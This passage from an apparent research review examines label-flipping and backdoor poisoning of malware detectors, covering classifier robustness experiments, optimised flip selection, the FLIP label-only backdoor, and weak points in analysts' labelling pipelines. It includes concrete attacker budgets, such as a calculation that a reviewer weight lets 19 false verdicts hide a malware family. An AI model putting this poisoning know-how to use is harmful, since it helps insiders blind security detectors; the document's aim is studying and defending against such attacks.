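| Logistic regression | 92.33% | 83.26% | 77.58% | 78.38% |
| Support vector machine | 92.03% | 66.99% | 75.39% | 78.58% |
| Random forest | 83.65% | 80.13% | 72.80% | 96.54% |
| Perceptron | 75.39% | 40.16% | 49.37% | 75.16% |
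| Stochastic gradient descent | 72.98% | 72.39% | 62.69% | 78.56% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 71.93% | 83.33% | 76.85% | 77.60% |
| Decision tree | 59.65% | 51.92% | 40.26% | 96.54% |

(The perceptron and the model trained by stochastic gradient descent are linear, and the multilayer perceptron is a small neural network.)

Aryal and colleagues conclude that random forest, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and the multilayer perceptron are robust, but the table can't support such a ranking. The decision tree was only 59.65% accurate before any labels were flipped, whereas classifying every file as malware would have been 65% accurate. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the tree learned quirks of the training files. But nearest neighbours reached 97.42% on the same split, so the new files must closely resemble the training files, and a tree should classify them well too.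 A fault in preparing the test data, such as scaling it differently from the training data, would be a more natural explanation.

Other models improved when more labels were false. The multilayer perceptron gained 11 points of accuracy with 10% of the labels flipped. The support vector machine's reported recall fell from 85.94% to 31.16%, then rose to 60.37% at the 20% level. Aryal and colleagues suggest that, past some point, further random poisoning can slightly help a model. A simpler possible explanation is that the results are unstable, since the researchers trained each model only once per level.

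The recall figures also have the same problem as those of Ramirez and colleagues. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of test files in the "positive" class. With the original labels, that share is 35%, which is the share of benign files, although the text defines positive as malware. With the classes swapped, the support vector machine's recall on files labelled malicious fell from about 95% to 89% and then 86%, and the large swing was in its results on benign files.

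After flipping, the implied positive share rises to 38% and then 41%, exactly as it would if 10% and then 20% of both classes in the test set had been flipped. Aryal and colleagues, however, write that they left the test data alone. If the test labels did change, a perfect detector would have scored only 90% and 80% accuracy, and much of the apparent damage comes from comparing correct predictions with wrong labels. Changed test labels still wouldn't explain every result, because nearest neighbours scored 82.15% at the 20% level, above the 80% that a perfect detector would have scored.

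The last column of the table has caused confusion in later work. The decision tree and the random forest scored 96.54% on their own corrupted training data. A model can only score that high by reproducing the false labels, so the scores show a lack of robustness, though Aryal and colleagues at one point cite such results as a sign of robustness. *Deep Behavioral Analysis*, discussed below, copies these training figures into a comparison of how models perform under poisoning.

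Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, produced cleaner curves on a different problem. They trained ten kinds of model to classify malware into seven families using opcodes, the machine instructions in the program file. More than half of the 8,054 samples came from one family, Winwebsec. They flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family at random.

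The support vector machine's accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the labels were false, and it fell sharply only after 70%. The multilayer perceptron did slightly better. The random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly from the first 10% of false labels.

The 50% limit on false labels for an ideal detector applies when there are two classes, so surviving 60% with seven classes doesn't contradict it. If 70% of a family's labels are false and spread evenly over the other six families, the correct label still has 30% and each wrong one has less than 12%. With that even spread, the correct label remains the most common until about 86% of the labels are false. With two classes, every false label supports the same wrong answer, so the correct label loses its majority at 50%. The robustness that Bhargava and Stamp measured therefore can't carry over to a detector that chooses between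 malicious and benign. Their data also has no benign class, so the errors they measured are confusions between families rather than missed malware.

### Do some algorithms resist false labels better?

Paracha, Arshad and colleagues made the fullest comparison on two-class security data in *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, whose title refers to the behavior of the algorithms. They randomly flipped between 5% and 25% of labels, in both directions, in four datasets made up mainly of network traffic, and trained six algorithms on each.

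The random forest was the most robust to false labels, and the single decision tree was the least. On one set of network attacks, falsifying 15% of the labels reduced the decision tree's accuracy by about 15% and the random forest's by 8.5%. The forest combines the votes of many trees, so when a false label causes errors in some trees, the others often outvote them.

Paracha and colleagues also varied k, the number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour method. This directly tests the prediction that larger neighbourhoods average out random flips. The table shows accuracy.

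| Dataset | k = 3, correct labels | k = 3, 25% flipped | k = 15, correct labels | k = 15, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotDroid | 97.5% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| CTU-13 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 96.6% | 87.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 81.6% | 64.5% | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.6% | 73.5% | 99.4% | 90.4% |

Using 15 neighbours instead of 3 reduced the damage from flipped labels in all four datasets, as theory predicts, and added almost no errors when the labels were correct. But the damage was larger than predicted. If each label flips independently and all neighbours belong to the same class, 25% false labels should cause about 16% errors at k = 3 and under 2% at k = 15. The measured losses were 17 to 28 points at k = 3 and 6 to 9 points at k = 15. Overlap between the classes may account for some of the gap, which Paracha and colleagues do not explain.

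They recommend 10–15% poisoning as the most effective for an attacker, because 5% had little effect and 25% did enough damage to attract attention. This advice suits an attacker who wants to lower accuracy in general, but hiding the 200-trace family in the earlier example required flipping only 0.6% of the training labels.

Some of their other figures are unreliable. In the tables of attack success, the support vector machine and the naive Bayes classifier have identical values in all 20 cases. The tables also contain negative values, which are impossible for a share of misclassified samples.

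Set side by side, the four comparisons disagree:

| Experiment | Task | Held up best | Held up worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramirez and colleagues | Malicious or benign, Android system calls | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
| Paracha and colleagues | Malicious or benign, mostly network traffic | Random forest | Decision tree |
| Aryal and colleagues | Malicious or benign, static features | No reliable ranking | No reliable ranking |
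| Bhargava and Stamp | Seven malware families, opcodes | Multilayer perceptron | Random forest |

The random forest ranks first in one experiment and last in another. This may be partly because random forests vary, and one whose trees have small leaves fits false labels more closely than one with large leaves. The experiments also differ in their number of classes, their features and how they define flip rates, so the choice of algorithm alone may not explain the rankings.

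The firmest result is that single decision trees did worst in both two-class experiments with a usable ranking. Boosting, which in theory is especially vulnerable to random label noise, had mixed results. Bhargava and Stamp found that a standard gradient boosting machine was robust to flipped labels, while XGBoost and LightGBM, two faster versions of gradient boosting, were much less so.

These results don't show which choice would work well against an attack on one family, because averaging reduces the effect of random flips but helps the attacker once most of the family's labels are false.

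### How close these tests come to hiding one family

Random flips almost never give a family a majority of false labels, unless the family is tiny. If an experimenter flips 25% of malicious labels at random, a family with three traces has a 16% chance of getting at least two false labels. Experimenters with data from random flips could therefore learn something about very small families by reporting recall for each family, but no one did so in these experiments.

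Two experiments on static features measured a chosen group separately. In both, the attacker changed program files, either along with the labels or instead of them, so neither experiment tested an attacker who changed only labels.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used tools that modify malware so that it keeps working but looks harmless to a classifier. They added some of these modified files to the training data of a LightGBM detector, labelled a chosen share of them as benign, and tested the detector on other modified files. Before the attack, 26.1% of the test files escaped detection. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% escaped. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 both before and after the attack.

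This is the clearest measured case of a detector failing on one group while its standard test results stay the same. The wrong labels caused the failure, because adding the same kind of files with correct labels made the detector better at catching them.

Evasion rose above its starting level once 20% of the added files were mislabelled, well short of a majority. The majority rule from the previous section assumes that all members of a group look alike to the model, but files modified by several different tools do not, so the detector can miss some kinds while still catching others. In a second, more varied dataset, detection still improved with 20% of the added files mislabelled, so the share of false labels needed to increase evasion depends on the data.

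The experiment has limits that matter for behavioural detectors. The modification tools leave marks in the file that LightGBM can learn as a separate pattern, whereas a real family may share most of its behaviour with other malware. The first dataset was also unusually uniform. A detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second dataset, so the near-perfect F1 score overstates the detector's quality.

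The other experiment targeted real families. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), the attacker altered benign files to resemble a malware family and left their labels correct. With 1% of the training data poisoned, a LightGBM detector's accuracy on the chosen family fell from 95% to 47% on average. For families that were absent from the training data, it fell to 39%. As the attacker poisoned more data, accuracy on everything else also dropped quickly, which would make a larger attack easier to notice. As in a label-flipping attack, the training data contains samples that look like the family but are labelled benign. Here, though, the family's real samples keep their malicious labels, which weakens the effect. Flipping labels removes those correct examples as well as adding misleading ones, so it should need fewer changes for the same effect,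 although nobody has tested this.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) credits Sasaki and colleagues with the first poisoning attack meant to hide a specific malware family from a detector. It also notes that defenders would find such an attack much more easily if they checked each family individually.

Checking recall for each malware family can reveal label flipping even when the attacker also changes the validation labels. Suppose the attacker flips 60% of a family's labels in both the training and the validation data. The detector then calls the whole family benign, so the 40% of validation traces still labelled malicious all count as misses, and any per-family report would show 0% recall for that family. To avoid this, the attacker would have to flip every one of the family's validation labels, so that the family no longer appears among the malware,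 or choose a family so new that analysts have not yet named it.

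## Experiments in which an algorithm chose the labels to flip

The attackers in the previous experiments chose labels at random or by a simple rule. An attacker who has the training data and a copy of the learning algorithm can instead calculate which flips will do the most damage. Researchers have tested this mainly on small general-purpose datasets and photographs, where the calculated flips usually did far more harm than the same number of random ones. None of these experiments used records of running malware.

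### The attacker's problem has two levels

In 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, gave the problem a general form. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips the i-th label and 0 otherwise, and let θ(z) be the parameters that training produces from the resulting labels. The attacker looks for the z that maximises

Σ ℓ(f_θ(z)(x), y), subject to Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ C.

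The first sum runs over correctly labelled test samples, cᵢ is the cost or risk of flipping label i, and C is the attacker's budget. In a malware setting, the cost could be higher for samples that a second analyst is likely to check. Xiao and colleagues set every cost to 1, so their budget is the number of flips.

θ(z) makes this problem hard to solve. The attacker chooses the flips (the outer level), the defender then trains on them (the inner level), and the attacker can't know what a set of flips achieves without working out the result of that training. Trying every set is impractical, because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues stopped their exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core machine. Even the simplest problems of this two-level type are strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them in reasonable time.

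An algorithm that scores each flip separately can miss the best set of flips, because flips interact. In a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 3, a sample with three malicious neighbours is still classified as malicious after one of their labels is flipped, but as benign after two are. An attacker who counted only wrong verdicts would see no benefit in the first flip. Practical attacks therefore usually maximise a quantity that changes gradually, such as the loss.

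### Shortcuts for finding damaging flips

Early work attacked support vector machines. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker who controlled some of the training data could subvert them. One heuristic from this line of work chooses flips that tilt the classifier's boundary as far as possible from its original direction, regardless of test error.

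Xiao and colleagues used a different substitute, an algorithm that looks for a set of labels that the original classifier fits very poorly but a newly trained one can fit well. A model that fits these false labels closely must do badly on the true ones, so the defender's own training helps the attacker. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the labels and adjusting the classifier, and took about three seconds on 300 samples.

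They compared it with three simpler strategies on ten public datasets, each time training on 200 samples, half from each class. Random flipping represented ordinary noise. Flipping the samples nearest the boundary imitated a careless labeller who gets hard cases wrong, and flipping the furthest ones imitated a malicious labeller who mislabels easy cases. The table shows the share of labels each strategy had to flip before the classifier was wrong half the time, averaged here over the ten datasets.

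| Labels flipped | Straight boundary | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the boundary first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| At random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 27.3% | 11.0% |

Xiao and colleagues write that their algorithm needed fewer flips than the other strategies for both kinds of boundary. For straight boundaries, however, it had no advantage over the malicious labeller on average, and the malicious labeller did better on four of the ten datasets. A dishonest analyst may therefore be able to do serious damage to a simple model without an algorithm. Careless errors on hard cases did the least harm, even less than random errors.

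For classifiers with curved boundaries, the algorithm needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. Some of these classifiers must have been weak to begin with, though, because on one dataset randomly flipping 6.6% of the labels was enough to make the classifier no more accurate than chance. The small training sets also helped the attacker. When Xiao and colleagues increased them from 100 to 300 samples, the share of labels the algorithm had to flip rose on nine of the ten datasets.

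Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used a greedy search to choose which labels to flip. At each step, their algorithm tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the model each time, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on separate validation data. It never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss the best combination. They assumed the attacker knows the training data, the features and the learning algorithm, and described this as an unrealistic worst case.

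They trained linear classifiers on 100 samples from each of three datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer diagnoses, 6.0 on handwritten digits (ones against sevens) and 4.5 on spam. (The paper also proposes a way to correct suspicious labels.)

The greedy search needs far fewer training runs than an exhaustive one, but it still scales badly. Choosing 20 flips among 100 labels takes 1,810 training runs. Choosing 120 among the 20,000 traces from the earlier example would take about 2.4 million, which is impractical for any model that takes more than a moment to train. An attacker would have to use a small sample of the data or a faster way to estimate each flip's effect.

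In 2017, Demontis, Biggio and colleagues applied the boundary-tilting attack to malware in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, using about 12,000 malicious and 5,000 benign PDF files. Each of their 736 features counts how often a particular JavaScript function occurs in the file, so the data are similar in form to a behavioural detector's system-call counts. Their graphs show overall accuracy, which doesn't measure how much malware the classifier missed. In a toy example with 60 points, 18 chosen flips raised a support vector machine's error from 3% to 60%.

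All these attacks are designed to increase error across the whole dataset. An attacker who wants to hide one family would instead maximise the loss on that family's traces, and would probably want to limit errors elsewhere. If the traces are nearly identical, as in the 200-trace example, any 101 flips have the same effect, so there is little to optimise. An algorithm could help more with a family whose versions behave differently, by finding the traces whose labels affect how the most other traces are classified, but none of these papers tested that.

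### Planting a backdoor through labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, the label-only backdoor mentioned earlier. In the main experiments, the goal was to make the model classify trucks as deer when the trigger was present.

Jha and colleagues avoided the two-level problem by imitating a model that already had the backdoor. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each determined by a batch of samples. They trained a model on photographs that carried the trigger and recorded these steps. They then looked for labels that would make training on the unaltered photographs follow nearly the same steps. A model that took exactly the same steps would end with the same parameters, including the backdoor, without being trained on any photograph that carried the trigger. Comparing single steps is also much easier than calculating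 the outcome of a complete training run.

This can work because training on each false label shifts the model's parameters in some direction, and many such shifts can add up to the one that training on triggered photographs would have produced. Choosing photographs by their similarity to the trigger worked about as well as choosing trucks at random, and both methods needed roughly ten times as many flips as FLIP.

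The results depend heavily on the trigger. The table shows the share of triggered truck photographs that the model classified as deer after training on 50,000 photographs in ten classes.

| Labels flipped | Faint wave over the whole image | Patches in all four corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

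With 1,500 flips and the wave trigger, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.4% to 89.9%. Dey and Islam reproduced the wave result but got only 32.4% with a patch trigger. Their patch changed nine pixels, while the original had a nine-pixel patch in each corner, which may explain part of the gap.

The 3% budget understates how much FLIP changes the attacked class. Dey and Islam counted 1,297 of the 1,500 flips among the 5,000 truck photographs, so about 26% of truck labels were false. If the whole 2.5-point loss in overall accuracy fell on trucks, accuracy on that class would drop by 25 points.

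FLIP doesn't require an exact copy of the victim's model. Labels designed with one neural network, ResNet-32, gave 98% success when the victim trained a larger related network, ResNet-18. Success fell to 40% when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large pre-trained model of a different type. Knowing the training data mattered more than knowing the model, and the attack weakened steadily as the attacker knew less of the data.

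### What carries over to behavioural traces

Needing the training data is a serious obstacle for an attacker in malware labelling. A malicious analyst may see only the samples in their own queue, and has to label them before the rest of the training set exists. An intruder with access to the whole label store is in a better position, but still needs the traces, or enough similar programs to record substitute traces. To build a substitute model, the attacker must also know roughly how the defender turns traces into features. FLIP's transfer results don't test an attacker without that knowledge, because all the models took the same photographs as input.

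Path matching also assumes a model that learns in small parameter steps. Random forests and boosted trees, which are common in malware detection, don't learn this way. An attacker could choose the labels using a neural network and hope that they also work against tree models, but Jha and colleagues tested only neural networks.

Flipping labels can't teach a linear detector or a decision tree to respond to a trigger, such as a sequence of system calls, that appears in no training trace. In a linear detector, each training trace changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value in that trace, and the trigger's count is zero in every one. A decision tree can't split on that count because it is the same in every trace. Photographs don't have this problem, since almost every pixel varies across the training set and labels can affect how the model uses it.

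A label-only trigger for malware would therefore have to use behaviour already in the training data, perhaps common calls in an unusual combination. But if some training malware already shows the complete behaviour, the attacker can just relabel that malware as benign, much as Ramirez and colleagues did with their chosen call sequences. Elaborate path matching would be useful mainly when the training data contains the parts of the trigger but not the combination.

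The malware must also perform the trigger behaviour reliably. An attacker can add the same pattern to every photograph, but a program may crash, wait, or behave differently on a user's machine than in the sandbox. The detector may also classify the program before the trigger behaviour occurs. Image experiments can't measure these failures.

Having two classes instead of ten helps the attacker because every malicious label that changes becomes "benign", the answer the attacker wants. But it may also mean flipping a larger share of the training set. Trucks are a tenth of the photographs, so flipping 26% of their labels changes 2.6% of the training set. If half of a training set is malware and the attacker wants the trigger to work for all of it, the same flip rate would change 13%. Nobody has shown whether a malware backdoor would need the same rate, a similar number of flips, or something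 else. An attacker targeting a single small family would need far fewer flips, but could flip that family's labels directly, without a trigger.

### Malware backdoors with and without false labels

The closest evidence on malware involves static detectors and altered files. In *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (2023), D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues attacked MalConv and AvastNet, two neural networks that read the raw bytes of a program file. They trained both on 500,000 files and then poisoned a later update. The trigger was a random string of bytes added where it would not affect how the program runs.

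With false labels, the attacker added the trigger to malware and labelled it benign, while with correct labels the attacker added the trigger only to benign files. The table shows the best results, measured as the share of triggered malware that escaped detection.

| Attack | AvastNet | MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| False labels, aiming for the most evasion | 90% | 91% |
| False labels, preserving detection of ordinary malware | 82% | 79% |
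| Correct labels | 39.4% | 8.5% |

After an update without poisoning, the two networks missed only 1% and 4% of the same malware. The attack with correct labels therefore barely affected MalConv, even when poisoned files made up 30% of the data. With this simple trigger, the attack's success clearly depended on false labels, probably because fitting them requires the network to learn a feature that marks files full of malicious code as benign.

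The attacker altered the training files in both cases, so this still isn't a label-only attack. The attacks with false labels also used a 30% poisoning rate, and the attacker decided when training stopped. D'Onghia and colleagues suggest that a dishonest employee could have this much control, but someone who only assigns labels would not.

They also found a way to do without false labels, by replacing the fixed string with bytes calculated to produce a chosen pattern in MalConv's internal features. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model could hide all 4,000 test samples with a stated poisoning rate of 0.1%. An attacker who knew only the model's design could hide 32% with a rate of 9%, and one who also knew a fifth of the original training data could hide 38% with a rate of 3%. The poisoning rates aren't directly comparable, because the paper equates 0.1% with 32 files but 3% with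 about 15,000, which implies different totals. The large drop in success from complete to partial knowledge suggests that false labels are most useful to an attacker who can't obtain a close copy of the model.

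## How analysts label malware data, and why manual labelling is a weak point

Manual labelling gives an attacker several points at which to flip a malware label. A few analysts judge a small share of the incoming files, and each verdict can set the label of many training traces. Analysts also mislabel files by accident often enough that a deliberate error may not stand out.

### From the review queue to the training set

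Manual labelling starts with choosing which files a person will examine. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) reports that a security company can collect more than a million unique files a day. Only a tiny fraction of them reaches a human expert. The paper cites earlier work on malware from advanced persistent threats, which are long campaigns by capable attackers. Most of the samples in that work had been in malware collections for months or years before anyone discovered the attacks, because no analyst had looked at them closely.

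Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professional analysts from 18 companies for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*. The analysts got their samples from clients, public repositories, security products and other teams. They commonly gave variants of known malware a low priority, and ten of them prioritised newer malware. The most common workload was 5 to 20 samples a week. Labelling was the main task for few of these analysts. Most extracted malicious behaviour, wrote reports or tracked attackers' methods, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about people who label training data.

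Many analysts then gather evidence by extracting text strings from the file and running it in a sandbox to see which processes it starts, which files and registry keys it changes and which servers it contacts. If the program does nothing suspicious, some run it again on a physical machine and may then read its disassembled code. Malware authors try to defeat each of these steps, so the evidence can be misleading before the analyst makes any decision. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues note in *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* that evasive malware remains very hard to analyse.

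The time analysts spend on a verdict varies widely. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) cites an average of ten hours for a full analysis of an unfamiliar sample. Professionals often need less than 30 seconds to decide only whether a file is malicious or benign. Companies can also save time by grouping similar files, analysing one file from each group and giving its label to the rest. If that label is wrong, whether by mistake or on purpose, the whole group is mislabelled.

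*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco stores verdicts in a system that detects attacks on language models and is modelled on malware detection. Human reviewers see borderline cases and detections from customer traffic first. Analysts can correct machine-made labels in a web application, and a central table holds every label for each item, along with its source. The system then computes a single "golden label" from all the information it holds about the item. The damage from one false human label depends on how that computation ranks the sources.

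Every trace then inherits its file's label, so one verdict can label many traces. In the data used by Kaya and colleagues, about 500 malware files produced 19,400 training traces from users' machines, roughly 40 per file, and a few files had more than 400. For training, they set a limit of four traces per file. Even with that limit, the 200-trace family from the earlier example could consist of only 50 files, in which case an attacker would need 26 false verdicts to mislabel most of its traces.

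Finally, an engineer or a script joins the labels to the traces and exports the result as a training set. The table shows where someone could introduce a false label. These points are inferred from who handles the label at each step, not from reported incidents.

| Step | Who could cause a false label | What evidence could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anyone who sets the priorities or works through the queue, by keeping files away from review | Queue logs, though a skipped file looks like any other unreviewed file |
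| Evidence | The malware's author, by hiding its behaviour, or an analyst who ignores or misreports what it did | The sandbox report, if the company keeps it |
| Verdict | The analyst | The analyst's name, the time and the stated reason, if the system records them |
| Storage | Anyone with editing rights, a database administrator, or an intruder using a stolen login | The edit history, unless the system overwrites old labels or the attacker can change the history too |
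| Inheritance | Anyone who controls how files are grouped or how labels are matched to traces | Files whose label differs from the verdict on them, or groups with unlike members |
| Export | An engineer who edits the exported set or the rule that combines labels | A mismatch between the store and the training set, or a change in the code history |

A dishonest analyst can be harder to detect than an intruder who edits the stored labels. The intruder may leave a login at an odd hour or a change that no analyst remembers making. Because deciding labels is the analyst's job, a false label would appear in the log as an ordinary verdict, and only someone who re-examined the file could tell that it was false.

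### How often honest analysts are wrong

Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, built an online game in which players judged 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious, from their sandbox reports. The 38 experts, most of them from industry, were right 80% of the time. On average they called 1.7 of the 11 malicious programs benign (15%) and 2.3 of the 9 benign programs malicious (26%). None of the 110 players, novices included, got all 20 right, and experts with more years of experience did no better than other experts.

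The game may have made the experts look worse than they are at work, because players lost points for each part of the report they opened, which encouraged them to decide with little evidence. But they spent about a minute and a half on each program, which is longer than many professional verdicts take.

The mistakes were spread very unevenly. More than 90% of the experts were right about ten of the programs, but more than 60% were wrong about three others. Those three were malware that infects other files, a component of the video game *Fallout 4*, and a harmless keyboard-shortcut tool that intercepts keystrokes much as spyware does. A second opinion is therefore less useful than it seems, because two honest analysts will often make the same mistake. Someone who deliberately mislabels a confusing program can also plausibly claim it was an honest mistake.

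Analysts in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks, make similar decisions about alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European centre six real alarms from their own network, with about five minutes for each. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. Three of the 12 did not recognise real traffic to a server that attackers use to control infected machines.

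The reference labels are also open to question. Moosmann and colleagues count one of the six cases as a false alarm, but according to a footnote it was a true alarm, because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the score falls to 54 of 72, or 75%.

The analysts were much worse at explaining their decisions. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions had a correct explanation. Some analysts copied the text of the alarm, and one wrote that the "action was prevented, it is OK". A company that requires a written reason for every label should expect many poor reasons from honest staff, so a dishonest analyst's poor reason wouldn't attract much attention. The study covers a single centre and concerns alarms, not program files, so its error rates may not apply to malware labelling.

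False alarms also make wrong dismissals harder to notice, because someone who dismisses many alarms in a row may be doing the job well. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people working in security operations centres, who confirmed that their tools raise many false alarms and that staff have to check them by hand.

### What reviewers add to a detector

The most detailed test of human review in malware detection is *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* by Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015). They used 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Each file came with static features and sandbox records of its API calls, file and registry changes, processes and network traffic. They retrained a logistic regression detector every week and tested it on the following week's files.

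Each week, the system labelled the new files for training in four steps:

1. If antivirus engines agreed that a file was malicious, the system labelled it malicious.
2. If the engines had not detected the file but the current detector gave it a very high score, the system also labelled it malicious.
3. From the remaining files, the system sent those with the highest scores to the reviewers, up to a fixed budget.
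4. It labelled everything else benign.

The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| Training labels | Recall |
|---|---|
| No reviewers | 72% |
| 10 accurate reviews a day | 77% |
| 80 accurate reviews a day | 89% |
| 80 reviews a day by reviewers who catch 90% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of benign files | 82% |
| 80 accurate reviews a day, static features only | 84% |

With 80 accurate reviews a day, the detector also caught 42% of the 6,873 malicious files that every antivirus engine had missed when they first appeared.

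The reviewer in this experiment was a program, not a person. It looked up how antivirus engines classified each file at least eight months after the file first appeared, and counted the file as malicious if four or more of 32 engines flagged it. The results therefore show the value of having those later antivirus verdicts early. A human analyst might do worse, or might find malware that the engines never detect.

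The imperfect reviewers made random errors, with one error rate for malware and another for benign files. This is in effect class-conditional noise, which theory predicts is the milder kind. A real reviewer who catches 90% of malware could miss a tenth of every family, or miss all of one family that makes up a tenth of the malware. Miller and colleagues tested only random misses, so the 82% figure doesn't show what would happen if a reviewer deliberately labelled one family benign.

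The labour needed for 80 reviews a day depends on how thorough they are. If each analyst reviewed 5 to 20 samples a week, the work would require 28 to 112 analysts. At 30 seconds per file, one person could finish each day's reviews in 40 minutes. The dataset contained about 1,200 new files a day, so reviewers saw roughly 7% of them. At a company that collects a million files a day, 80 reviews would cover 0.008%, although the company could train on only a sample of those files.

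Miller and colleagues also measured how labels change as they age. Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five malicious verdicts between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost five or more. Errors in fresh labels are therefore mostly new malware labelled benign. The detector's measured recall without reviewers rose from 72% to 91% when the researchers trained it on labels that became available only months later. A developer who tests a detector this way will overestimate how well it works in practice.

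Correcting labels sooner improved recall. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 76% with the labels available at the time, 80% when the researchers revealed each file's mature label four weeks after the file first appeared, and 84% when they revealed it after one week.

Mostly benign labels on a new malware family give defenders little reason to suspect an attack, because antivirus engines normally take time to detect new malware. As the engines begin to detect the family, their verdicts will start to contradict the false labels. If the pipeline lets these later verdicts override the analyst's, the attack works only on detectors trained before then. Otherwise, the false labels can stay in the training data indefinitely.

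### A default and a weight that favour "benign"

In Miller and colleagues' design, unreviewed files count as benign unless the antivirus engines or the current detector flag them. Files that the engines already detect never reach the reviewers, so a dishonest reviewer cannot mislabel well-known malware. But the reviewer could keep the benign label on new malware by calling it benign or, if the system allows it, by never reviewing it.

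If all labels counted equally, the default label would also limit the damage, because a file that the reviewer falsely calls benign would have had that label without any review. A reviewer who called every file benign would only waste the review budget, and recall would return to about 72%.

The other choice removes that limit. Miller and colleagues gave each file that a reviewer called benign ten times the normal weight in training, but gave no extra weight to files that reviewers called malicious. This was reasonable because the reviewers saw files with high scores, and a single label at normal weight would rarely stop the detector from flagging a harmless file of that kind. Weighting only the benign verdicts gave the best results in their tests, which included no hostile reviewers.

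They did not work out what the weight would do in the hands of a hostile reviewer, but the calculation is short. Take a family of 200 identical samples, and suppose that a dishonest reviewer calls k of them benign. The other 200 − k have correct labels, from antivirus engines, the current detector or honest reviewers. The false labels outweigh the correct ones when

10k > 200 − k,

which holds from k = 19 upwards, since 19 false labels count as 190 against 181. Without the extra weight, the attacker needs 101. In the earlier training set of 20,000 traces, the poisoning budget would fall from about 0.5% to under 0.1%.

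The table repeats the calculation for other weights and for the threshold of 0.983 from an earlier example. The calculation assumes an ideal learner whose score for the family equals the weighted share of malicious labels.

| Weight of a reviewer's "benign" | False labels needed, threshold 0.5 | False labels needed, threshold 0.983 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 4 |
| 2 | 67 | 2 |
| 5 | 34 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 1 |

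An attacker needs even fewer false verdicts when traces inherit their file's label. If the 200 samples are four traces from each of 50 files, five false verdicts mislabel 20 traces, which is enough for the attack to succeed at a weight of ten and a threshold of 0.5.

The exact numbers would differ in Miller and colleagues' system, which also weights the two classes. It gives an error on a benign file a weight of 0.16 and an error on a malicious file a weight of 0.0048, a ratio of about 33 to 1. With the class and reviewer weights combined and a fixed threshold of 0.5, one false "benign" label from a reviewer would outweigh 199 correct malicious labels. But class weights lower the scores of all programs without changing their order, and developers who set the threshold by the false positive rate will lower it to match. The reviewer weight applies only to chosen files, so it changes the order,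 and moving the threshold can't undo that.

Logistic regression is a linear model, so the false labels would hide the family only if its features set it apart from other malware. Miller and colleagues' detector was a research system, and commercial pipelines may use a different weight or none.

By the same arithmetic, honest mistakes can also do this damage. At a weight of ten, false labels outweigh correct ones if reviewers check every sample in a family and miss more than one in eleven (9.1%). The experts in Aonzo and colleagues' game missed 15% of malware. In Miller and colleagues' system, antivirus engines supply many of the malicious labels, so false labels are less likely to outweigh correct ones. Still, the weight may be partly why imperfect reviewers lowered recall from 89% to 82%.

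### The case for analysts' labels

Despite these weaknesses, careful experts label malware better than automated methods. Joyce and colleagues collected 3,095 samples that experts had assigned to families in published reports. A majority vote of antivirus engines named the correct family for 62.10% of the samples, and AVClass, a popular tool that combines the engines' labels, did so for 46.78%.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroTruth*, found something similar for Android malware. Two labelling tools agreed with each other but contradicted the experts on 25.38% of the samples that both could name. Classifiers trained on expert labels were more than 96% accurate, but those trained on antivirus-derived labels were only about 60% accurate against the experts' labels. Both studies concern family names, and antivirus engines are probably more reliable at the simpler task of deciding whether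 a file is malicious.

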